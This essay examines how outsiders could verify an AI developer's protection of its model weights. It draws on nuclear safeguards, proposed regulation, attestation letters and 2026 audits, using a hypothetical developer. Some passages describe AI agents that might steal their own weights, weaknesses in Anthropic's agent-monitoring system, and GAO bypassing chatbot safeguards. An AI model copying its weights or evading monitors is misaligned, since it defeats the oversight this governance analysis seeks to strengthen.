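Each country declares how much material it has at each site. Inspectors compare the declaration with the site's books, count and weigh containers, and measure samples. They then balance the account:

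*material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock*

Suppose a storage facility starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120 and sends out 100. It should have 320 left. If inspectors measure only 311, they need to find out what happened to the other nine. The IAEA defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of material with which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. It sets this at eight kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

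Material accounting works less well at very large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the account could be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also puts seals on containers and cameras in storage areas. Seals show inspectors whether someone has opened a container, though they don't prevent anyone from opening it.

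Balancing the account works for plutonium because a theft leaves a shortage at a place inspectors can visit. It doesn't work for weights, which a thief can copy without removing the original. Suppose Northmoor declares 262 copies of its finished model: one on its cluster, one on each of 260 rented servers, and the backup. If a thief copies the backup, an inspector will still find all 262, and the extra copy will be somewhere inspectors can't visit.

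Counting copies can still reveal an undeclared copy on Northmoor's own machines, but to detect a theft, the assessor has to measure how much data leaves them. The nearest equivalent to the IAEA's significant quantity is 500 gigabytes, the size of Northmoor's compressed model. The IAEA also sets deadlines for detection based on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon, which is about a month for separated plutonium. For Northmoor, the equivalent deadline is 12 and a half days, the time a thief would need to send out a compressed copy using the spare capacity under Northmoor's traffic limit.

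Several of the IAEA's other tools would work for weights:

- Seals on server cages, disk slots and the equipment that limits outgoing data would show whether someone had opened them between visits.
- Cameras at the doors, and meters on the network that Northmoor's staff can't switch off, would record people and data leaving.
- Visits at short notice would give Northmoor little time to tidy up. The IAEA can demand access to some places within 24 hours, or two hours if its inspectors are already on the site.

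Seals and monitoring equipment have to be more reliable for model weights than for plutonium, because copying weights leaves the original in place. Inspectors can measure plutonium again if a camera in the store breaks for a weekend, but if a developer's network meter breaks, counting the known copies of the weights afterward won't show whether anyone made another. An assessor should therefore treat every gap in monitoring as time during which a theft could have happened, and ask for a second meter that works independently of the first.

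### What RAND found in other industries

Mitch and colleagues compared seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical plants, classified contracts, electricity, health records and payment cards. One of their tables adds an eighth, FedRAMP. They reviewed published research and, in early 2025, held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of whom were current employees of AI developers.

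The researchers concluded that a regime needs an overseer with enough legal authority, staff and expertise; clear security requirements; and ways to verify and enforce compliance. When one of these is weak, companies comply less. But the researchers had too little public data to say which regimes produce the best security. Their study is therefore better evidence about how to make companies follow rules than about whether the rules prevent theft.

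The weaknesses in verification are the most relevant to AI. The US health department at first relied mainly on hospitals, insurers and others to assess how well they protected patients' records. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many organisations lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department had a similar experience with contractors who assessed themselves. Outside checks can also be poor. Some of the scanning tools used to check companies that handle card payments missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses sometimes got certificates.

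Enforcement matters too. The electricity industry's security and reliability rules were once voluntary, and some companies didn't fully follow them. In 2005 Congress gave the industry's standards body the power to penalise companies. The government can no longer enforce the chemical regime because its legal authority expired in 2023.

Mitch and colleagues used these lessons to design a compulsory regime for AI, which they call SAFE-AI. Congress would turn CAISI, the government centre that tests AI models, into a regulator. The strictest rules would apply to the developers of the largest models. They would have to:

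- submit a plan to stop even sophisticated state attackers from stealing or altering the weights;
- report serious incidents within 72 hours and send in security figures every quarter;
- let inspectors visit, interview staff and compare the plan with what people actually do;
- accept trial attacks by government testers.

A developer that failed an inspection would get a deadline, such as 30 days for a critical weakness. If it missed the deadline, the regulator could fine it, publicise the failure, or stop it from training or releasing models. In the researchers' example, fines for the worst failures start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to 2% of annual revenue. If Northmoor earned $2 billion a year, its fine would reach the $40 million limit after six days. Further delay wouldn't increase the fine, so the regulator's power to stop training would then matter much more.

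### Whether this would work for AI developers

At least four conditions help these older regimes work. AI developers meet only some of them.

| Condition | Cleared companies and reactors | US frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| A permission the government can withdraw | A facility clearance or a reactor licence | No general licence to train or run models |
| Stable technology | Reactors that run for decades | Code that changes every day |
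| Trusted, expert inspectors | Hundreds, though too few at DCSA | Few who understand both AI clusters and state attackers |
| Few sites | 95 reactors, but more than 12,500 cleared facilities | A handful of companies, with weights in many data centres |

The biggest difference is that AI developers don't need a licence, so a developer can refuse an inspection today and keep training. Giving an inspector the power to stop it would probably take a new law. One advantage is that there are few developers, so inspectors could get to know each one well. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency spent about $163 million on its whole industrial security mission in 2025, or roughly $13,000 per facility. Even at 100 times that rate, inspecting ten developers would cost the government about $13 million a year.

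Inspectors could handle fast-changing technology by concentrating on what changes slowly. Northmoor may change its models every month, but its doors, server cages, approval rules and traffic limits should change much less often. The rules inspectors apply could still become outdated. For example, an independent review found that the government hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade.

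The best argument for copying these regimes is that a developer doesn't suffer all the harm when its model weights are stolen. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical plant, and the government regulated those plants because their owners had too little reason to protect the neighbours. A common rule would also help a developer that wants better security but fears falling behind less careful rivals. It wouldn't help against rivals in countries without such a rule, and Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could give those rivals an advantage.

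The main burden would fall on developers, who would have to build the defences and wait for approvals. Industry representatives told the US Government Accountability Office that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency can take a year to approve a reported change such as new ownership. A developer that had to wait a year before using a new data centre would probably oppose the regime or move its work abroad. Inspectors could shorten the wait by approving types of site in advance and checking each new site soon after it opened. Small developers might still struggle, so it makes sense to apply the strictest rules only to the largest models.

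There is also less evidence of danger than there was for some older industries, since nobody has yet shown that a theft of weights caused a disaster. How much regulation is justified therefore depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks a stolen model would be. Waiting for proof is risky, though, because a developer can't take the weights back after a theft.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Like private testers, inspectors would be a target for spies, and their records would cover every developer. If inspectors needed US security clearances, foreign experts couldn't join them. Publishing only combined results would also protect the companies better than it would inform the public. With 95 reactors, the public can learn something about the industry from a report of one failed exercise without learning which plant failed. If a regulator announced that one of five AI developers had failed, customers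 would suspect all five and still not know which one to avoid. A regulator could instead name each developer and publish its overall rating, the date of the inspection and whether it had fixed the serious problems, while keeping the weaknesses secret.

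## Confidential audits with a public attestation letter

If Northmoor published a full account of its defences, both customers and thieves would study it closely. Neither group would learn anything if the company announced only that experts had approved its security. Brundage and colleagues call this conflict the *transparency-security trade-off*, a term from arms control. The information outsiders need to trust a promise is often sensitive, or hard to separate from other sensitive information.

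A common compromise is to let an assessor see everything but publish only a limited conclusion. The assessor signs an *attestation letter* stating what it examined and concluded, without the details. Shareholders similarly rely on an auditor's opinion of a company's accounts without seeing the invoices. Customers then have to trust the assessor instead of taking Northmoor's word for its security. How much they can trust it depends largely on choices that Northmoor and the assessor make before anyone writes the letter.

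### Before the work starts

First, someone has to appoint and pay a firm to do the audit. The audit's credibility depends most on who can dismiss that firm. If Northmoor's head of security can replace the firm after reading a harsh draft, the firm has a reason to soften it. Northmoor could leave dismissal to its board, appoint the firm for three years, and pay a fixed fee whatever the result.

Developers may also want a say over individual assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve each member of the teams that assess its models. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) A developer could reasonably reject someone who is about to join a rival, but if it never has to give a reason, it can pick lenient assessors.

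The assessor must also be independent. Brundage and colleagues argue that lead auditors should own no shares in the developer, and that people who move between developers and audit firms should wait before taking certain roles. Selling advice to the same client is especially risky. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and $27 million from consulting for it. The firm could therefore end up auditing work it had helped design.

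Next, the two sides should agree on the standard before anyone sees a result. They could choose RAND's August 2026 list for SL3 and write down what will count as a failure. Otherwise, Northmoor can argue that any control that fails was never important.

They also agree on the system boundary, which the assessor should be free to widen during the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn of *abstraction errors*, in which an audit's findings are accurate for the systems it examined but give a misleading picture of the company as a whole. For example, the assessor may discover only halfway through that the developer has preview versions for partners or a custom model in a customer's data centre.

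### Inside the company

The assessor then interviews staff and reads logs. Who chooses the people and the records matters most at this stage. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI selects which staff Apollo Research, one of its assessors, may speak to, and can withhold information for reasons that include security. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promises its assessors access to source code, monitoring systems and the engineers responsible for the work, depending on what each assessment needs. Those assessments cover how models behave and whether safeguards work, but a developer could set similar terms for an audit of weight security.

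At Northmoor, the assessor should be able to interview whichever engineer was on duty during an outage and copy logs directly from the system that produces them. If Northmoor refuses a request without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues say the assessor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

The assessor should choose the samples, the dates of surprise checks and the level of access at which trial attacks start. Otherwise, Northmoor could steer every test towards its best-run site. The assessor should also keep records detailed enough for a second firm to repeat the work.

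### From findings to a public letter

Once the assessor has drafted its findings, Northmoor can point out factual errors. It should do so in writing, so that the file shows what it objected to and what the assessor changed.

Northmoor then repairs the weaknesses and the assessor retests them. The assessor also has to decide whether to mention problems that Northmoor has already fixed. Suppose the assessor found a route to the weights in October and Northmoor closed it in November. A letter issued the following February could truthfully state that no serious weakness remained, and readers wouldn't learn that a gang could have used the route for ten months. The assessor should therefore give a conclusion for the whole period as well as for its last day.

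The most contested choice is who controls publication. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

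A right to redact secrets is much narrower than a right to approve the report, which would let Northmoor block a letter because it disliked the conclusion. But developers can also influence a report without blocking it. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting, says that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public data. The researchers said their main conclusions remained. Confidentiality may have justified removing the data, but it doesn't justify changing the tone.

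The Financial Express opinion column *Question mark over AI giants' audits* suggests letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold. The evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement would stay on record. Northmoor should also commit to publishing the letter before anyone knows the result, because if it can decide afterwards, the public will mostly see letters that report good results.

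Finally, the letter needs an expiry date and a list of events that would require a new audit. It should lapse unless the assessor renews it, because otherwise it can easily outlast the controls it describes.

### How sure the assessor is

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an assessor can be in its conclusions. They call the levels preliminary sketches. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI developers and could gain work if developers adopted the levels.

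| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, mainly through its API; some internal documents and interviews | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs; security documents; incident records; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; sustained concealment |
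| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, person or decision; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

By one very uncertain estimate, an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

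RAND's security levels measure how strong an attacker the defences would stop, whereas AALs measure how sure the assessor is. A letter needs to state both, because an assessor could be nearly certain that a developer stops only amateurs, or have weak evidence that it stops criminal gangs.

AAL-1 is too low for a claim about weight security, because someone testing a model through its API can see little more of the company than a customer can. At AAL-2, an assessor could find basic failures of security controls and gaps between written policy and practice. That might be enough for a limited claim, such as that certain controls worked at certain sites. But Northmoor claims to protect every copy of its weights, and a single badly guarded copy outside the assessor's sample would make that false. The full SL3 claim therefore needs about AAL-3.

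In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers and thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 if significant investment began soon. AAL-4 is meant for readers, such as a rival government, who assume the developer will cheat whenever it can. Even at high levels, an assessor would struggle to rule out some small actions, such as someone carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

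### Existing models for the letter

A SOC 3 report, the public version of a SOC 2 report, contains the auditor's opinion, management's statement and a short description of the system. It leaves out the list of exceptions, so a reader can't tell whether there were no failures that year or several.

Penetration testers often write a summary letter that the client can show to customers. It usually lists the testers' name, the dates and the systems in scope, and sometimes the number of findings at each severity level. These details make it more useful than an opinion alone, but the client usually decides who sees the letter, and the test may have been narrow.

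Financial auditors have a better system for expressing doubt, which assessors of weight security could adopt. Auditors can approve a company's accounts, approve them with stated reservations, declare them wrong, or refuse to give an opinion because they couldn't get enough evidence. Investors can learn a lot from a refusal, even though it reveals no secrets. Assessors would also need to explain the limits of their work, because the public often believes that a financial audit guarantees there was no fraud, whereas auditors promise only reasonable assurance.

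GAO, Congress's audit office, has shown how to publish an unwelcome conclusion about AI without helping attackers. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes covert tests of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. GAO reported that its investigators had bypassed the safeguards on all four and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours. It withheld the prompts and methods, and didn't name the platforms in its detailed findings. It agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms. GAO was testing jailbreaks, but an assessor could report a successful attack on a dummy model in the same way.

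### What internal audit can do

An internal audit team checks a company's controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers responsible for those controls. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) include protection of model weights in what such a team could audit. They note that access controls and monitoring change more slowly than models, so findings about these controls should stay valid for longer.

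Internal auditors could do much of the routine work, such as comparing copies of the weights with approvals every month. They could also read the most sensitive logs, so fewer outsiders would need to see them. An outside assessor could then repeat only a sample of their checks.

Internal auditors can't replace the outside auditor who signs the letter, however, because Northmoor employs them and they report to its board. If the board ignored a warning, the public might never hear of it. Gomez and colleagues also discuss hiring an outside firm to do the internal audit, which would make the audit more independent but expose more secrets.

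### Two letters for Northmoor

An uninformative letter might read: "An independent firm has completed a comprehensive review of Northmoor's security. It found a mature programme in line with industry best practice." This could be true even if the firm had spent only two days reading policies, or if the developer's security could stop only amateurs.

An informative letter would cover the points below. The third column shows how the assessor could make a point less precise, or *coarsen* it, where the details would help a thief.

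| Part | Precise version | Version safe to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | RAND's SL3 list of August 2026, with 262 controls | The same |
| Attackers | Criminal groups; any one employee of Northmoor or its cloud providers; a group that bribes one of them | The same |
| Sites | Northmoor's cluster; 200 servers at Cloud A; 60 servers and a backup at Cloud B | Every known site that holds the weights, including two cloud providers |
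| Dates | 1 January to 31 December 2026 | The same |
| Exclusions | State attackers; a break-in at Cloud B's data centre | State attackers; break-ins at data centres |
| Controls | 250 tested, of which nine failed at least once; 12 missing, all at Cloud B | The same numbers, without the location |
| Trial attack | Testers with an engineer's account sent out 360 of 500 gigabytes before defenders stopped them after nine days | Testers sent out most of a dummy model; Northmoor has since closed the route |
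| Serious findings | Two repaired; one open, because Cloud B's technicians can open servers unobserved | Two repaired; one open, with temporary protection in place |

The assessor would conclude that Northmoor had not fully kept its promise in 2026. Until Northmoor closed the route used in the trial attack, a gang with one employee's help could probably have stolen the weights. One serious weakness was still unfixed at the end of the year. The assessor would add that it had worked at AAL-2 and might have missed deliberate concealment. It would also state who paid, whether Northmoor had dismissed an earlier assessor, and when the letter would expire.

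A thief would gain little from knowing how many controls failed, but could use their location. If the assessor wrote that 12 controls were missing at "one cloud provider", a thief would have an even chance of guessing which one. The nine-day detection time would also help a thief, who could plan to finish before then. Northmoor could publish the detection time later, once its monitoring had improved.

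It is harder to decide what the letter should say about things the audit didn't test. Disclosing that nobody tested break-ins might help a thief, but customers would overrate the letter if the assessor left that out. The assessor can name the general category that wasn't tested and omit the location.

Before making a detail less specific, the assessor can ask whether knowing it would change how or where a thief attacks. If it would only put off a customer, it should stay in the letter. The assessor should also compare the new letter with last year's, because two letters that are harmless separately can reveal sensitive information together. If the number of missing controls falls by 12 just after Northmoor announces that it has left Cloud B, anyone can work out that those 12 controls were missing at Cloud B.

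### When the developer pays

An assessor with a fixed fee may still soften its conclusions to get next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting how much of a firm's revenue comes from one client. Other professions often use a threshold of 10% or 15%. Under a 10% limit, a firm that charged Northmoor $1 million would need at least $10 million in annual revenue. A large accounting firm could easily meet that requirement, but a small AI security specialist might not, and there are few other frontier developers it could take on as clients.

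Insurers or large customers could pay instead, or a regulator could run a fund that all developers pay into. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular way of funding audits, because there is little evidence about how well the options work. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits, but mainly where they would have to cover the losses. If someone used a stolen model to hurt strangers, Northmoor's insurer might not have to pay. A common fund seems better because the regulator could also choose the assessor, but probably only a government could make every developer contribute.

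### Shopping for a favourable opinion

Northmoor could ask three firms how they would interpret "SL3" and hire the most lenient. It could also dismiss a strict firm halfway through and start again with another.

Standard contracts and criteria would give developers less room to shop for a lenient auditor. Under US rules, a listed company that changes its financial auditor must announce the change within four business days, disclose recent disagreements with the former auditor, and ask that auditor to state in a letter whether it agrees with the company's account. Northmoor could also promise to do the same if it changes its security auditor.

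Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US listed companies. This body could have a second firm repeat an audit with the same access, and could withdraw the credentials of firms that did careless work. That would give assessors more to lose from a reputation for leniency, but the body would need legal powers that voluntary schemes lack.

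### Letters that outlive the system

Northmoor changes its code every day, so the letter would be useless if any change invalidated it. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as that part changes. An assessor could review how Northmoor makes security decisions once a year, examine major changes when they happen, and automatically monitor the settings that change fastest.

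Northmoor might need a new review whenever it starts using a new site or cloud provider, changes the approval software or the daily limit on outgoing data, gets a new owner, or has a serious incident. It would have to notify the assessor within a few days, and the assessor would then mark the letter "under review" on a public page until it had checked the change. The notice wouldn't need to give the reason and would be the same for a new data centre as for a break-in. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to require a review, so the assessor and developer would have to settle that in the contract.

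### The assessor as a target

Like testers and government inspectors, an assessor would attract spies, because it would hold a list of weaknesses for every developer it audited. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving outside evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time, and planning as if an intruder had already got in. Their study concerns people who test models, but someone auditing weight security can avoid one of the worst risks because they never need a readable copy of the weights.

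The audit notes still need protection. The assessor could keep them at Northmoor, on a computer with no network connection, encrypted with a key that only the assessor holds. It could also divide the work so that no one person knows every weakness. Since the notes could help a thief steal the weights, the assessor should be able to stop at least the attackers that Northmoor can stop.

Some precautions would make the audit less independent. According to Reuters, developers and evaluators have discussed having company staff observe outside teams and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An engineer may not admit to bypassing a control while a colleague from headquarters is listening. If the second rule applied to whole firms, each firm could have only one frontier developer as a client at a time, which would make it harder to limit the share of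 its revenue that came from that client. Northmoor could avoid the first problem by having its staff watch the assessor's use of computers but stay out of interviews. It could reduce the second by applying the restriction only to the few people who see the most sensitive findings.

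## Which outside checks have been made, and why there are few

Several frontier developers let outsiders examine more than their public documents in 2026. These reviews mostly covered how the companies' models behave, and none of those described below aimed to determine whether someone could steal the weights.

### What outsiders examined

METR did much of the outside checking. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot it ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering). METR was assessing the risk from misaligned AI agents (those that pursue aims their developer didn't intend). Such an agent might steal weights, but a developer also has to protect them from criminals,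 spies and its own staff.

METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. An assessor of weight security could make the same statement in an attestation letter without helping anyone steal the weights.

At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research also studied the Hugging Face attack, but they didn't review the company's internal security.

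The outside check that came closest to testing weight security was at Anthropic. According to ai.rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. The test is relevant to weight security because the monitoring system might have to catch an agent copying the weights. Outsiders know who did the test, how long it took and roughly what it found, which is more than they know about any test of Anthropic's two-person approval or its limits on outgoing data.

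Anthropic says it engages independent assessors to evaluate how well its cybersecurity works. It doesn't name them or give their conclusions on its transparency page, but directs readers to its Trust Center for the documents.

### What Anthropic's Risk Reports disclose

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The February 2026 *Risk Report* has about two pages on weight security, out of 104. The section names six kinds of attack, from hacked staff computers to physical break-ins, and lists ten controls with a sentence or two on each. It doesn't say who tested the controls or how they performed.

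Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic shows that it can publish test results for a safeguard. It reports that an AI supervisor that looks for harmful actions by coding agents caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks in an early trial. A comparable figure for weight security might be how often approvers refused test requests that gave false reasons.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report listed the same ten controls as in February but redacted caveats about six of them. In February, Anthropic had marked a redaction for only one control, two-person approval. Someone who read both unredacted versions could tell whether Anthropic had found more exceptions in those six months or had become more candid about exceptions it already had.

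Anthropic also says in the August report that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of zero-days. The admission about itself is credible because it has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, but it presumably hasn't inspected other developers' defences, so its claim about them is weaker evidence.

METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. The report has an appendix on weight security, but METR was assessing an argument about sabotage by the model, so even a favourable verdict wouldn't show that the controls prevent theft of the weights.

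METR then reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The review is good evidence that an outside reviewer can see confidential material and still disagree with Anthropic in public. A security firm could review the weight-security section in the same way.

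### When Anthropic must ask for a review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that a public reader couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust decides whether the redactions go that far. Redacting caveats about six security controls therefore doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to seek a review.

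The Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who help choose its directors, can request a review at any time. The blogger Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and he recommended that it do so next time.

Anthropic says it will choose reviewers with significant experience of testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, but it doesn't require experience in computer security. It may divide a report among reviewers by expertise, so it could send the weight-security section to a specialist without changing the policy. However, reviewers work from a written report and some answers to follow-up questions, and have 30 days to comment. In CISA's exercise at an infrastructure operator, the alert for new administrator accounts was switched off. Such a reviewer could have read about the alert without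 learning this.

Anthropic's roughly annual third-party review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Even in a year when someone stole the weights, the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time, that the right executives approved them, and that it disclosed each redaction. The review could still reveal that a developer ignores its own rules, which would be a reason to doubt its other promises.

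Anthropic grades its own progress on security goals. One project in its *Previous goals* was to simulate, at very small scale, how the company would work under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical protection. An inventory of what this would need and a first estimate of costs and timelines were due by 30 September. In October, Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components", but disclosed that it had not focused on physical security. The grade is defensible because Anthropic produced an inventory, but an outside grader might have called the goal partly met.

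### What ratings of public documents measure

Anyone who scores a developer's security from public documents can measure only what the developer promises and discloses. Such a score can rise even when the promise gets weaker. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded more insiders from the attackers it promised to stop, but it also defined those insiders more precisely. A scorer who gave points for clear definitions might therefore have raised Anthropic's mark.

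Northmoor could likewise get full marks for writing that two people approve every copy, even if its approvers never refused a request. A low score can still reveal that a developer hasn't said which attackers it means to stop, which the developer can fix by adding a sentence. But a high security score reflects only the quality of the document unless the scorers also examined the company.

### New arrangements in late 2026

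Developers and the US government announced several new kinds of outside scrutiny that autumn.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Whether it covers weight security |
|---|---|---|
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Started in October | Not specifically; METR assesses risks, incidents and company practices |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Agreements signed in November | Not specifically; they assess model behaviour and safeguards |
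| External auditors under the White House accord | Companies agreed to hire them by 31 December | Not named; the task is to monitor "model safety" |
| Anthropic's proposal on embedded evaluators | Due on 15 December | A policy proposal to governments, so not itself a check |

METR's access to Anthropic is the deepest of these. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced it on 15 October, about a month after its chief executive promised to embed outside evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, but not about customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

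Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions in a few predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. Under Anthropic's three-tier system, evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval before they publish.

These terms would suit an audit of weight security, but the team would need different skills and a different task. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. His objection is fair for a team assessing every risk at once, but a narrower audit would be more manageable. Six people each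 working 220 days a year would have 1,320 days in total, or about five for each of the 262 controls on RAND's SL3 list.

OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord, which may be true, because those commitments are less demanding than Altman's pledge.

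Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. Such controls might stop a model from copying its own weights, but the listed areas don't include theft by people.

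In December, the six signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls. A company could therefore hire an auditor a month before it settled the standards that the auditor would presumably apply. The accord also has no formal means of enforcement. Desai (2026) asked in an opinion article in *Schellman CEO* who would audit the auditors. The question is a good one, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits of this kind and could gain business from stricter rules for auditors.

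### Testing the explanations

Until a new list came out in August 2026, assessors had only RAND's short benchmark for SL3. That helps explain why developers haven't published an audit against SL3, but not why they publish so little about trial attacks, since testers can try to copy a dummy model without any standard. If the lack of a standard was the main obstacle, audits against the new list should start to appear in 2027.

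Qualified assessors are scarce too. Anthropic says there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviewing its Risk Reports, and METR's name comes up at four developers. But Anthropic and OpenAI both had agreements with evaluators within about nine weeks of their chief executives' pledges, and developers can already buy tests that imitate attacks by criminal gangs. The shortage therefore explains the lack of tests against state attackers better than it explains the lack of published tests at SL3.

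Developers have good reason to withhold details that could help thieves, but Anthropic has been quite open about weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents. It disclosed that one monitor samples only 0.2% of some internal traffic and that there are simple ways to disable the system, withholding only what those ways are. It could report on weight security the same way, by saying that testers had copied out a dummy model but omitting how they did it.

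Customers may also have little reason to ask for outside checks. If a thief copies Northmoor's weights, its customers' data may be untouched and their service continues, while strangers bear much of the risk. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, but the explanation fits the pattern in confidential computing, where Apple and Cohere offer more public evidence about protecting users' data than any frontier developer offers about protecting its weights. A government that buys AI is the most likely exception, because it also has to worry about what a foreign state could do with a stolen model.

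Legal risk is harder to test as an explanation because a developer that avoided an audit on its lawyers' advice would be unlikely to say so. The fear is reasonable, since a written finding, like the low score that the defence contractor MORSECORP got from its own consultant, makes it hard for a company to claim later that it didn't know about a problem. But the legal risk comes mainly from making a false claim or failing to correct one. A developer that published a bad score and a repair plan would face less of that risk, though it might lose customers.

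Developers change their systems all the time, which is a good reason to repeat audits but not a good reason to never publish one. Although Anthropic expects to become harder to protect as it adds computing sites at providers whose security varies, it listed the same ten main controls in February and August. The settings and exceptions for those controls may well have changed, but what an assessor learned in February about how Anthropic approves copies of its weights would still have been useful in August.

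The timing of the autumn's agreements suggests that public pressure matters more than these obstacles, though all of them are real. METR got its desks at Anthropic after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and after a public pledge that reporters and rivals could hold the company to. There has been no comparable public scandal over weight theft. A developer could test the other explanations by making a similar pledge about its weights, with a named assessor, a list of attackers and a publication date. If it then couldn't find an assessor or agree on what was safe to publish, outsiders would at least know which obstacle had stopped it.
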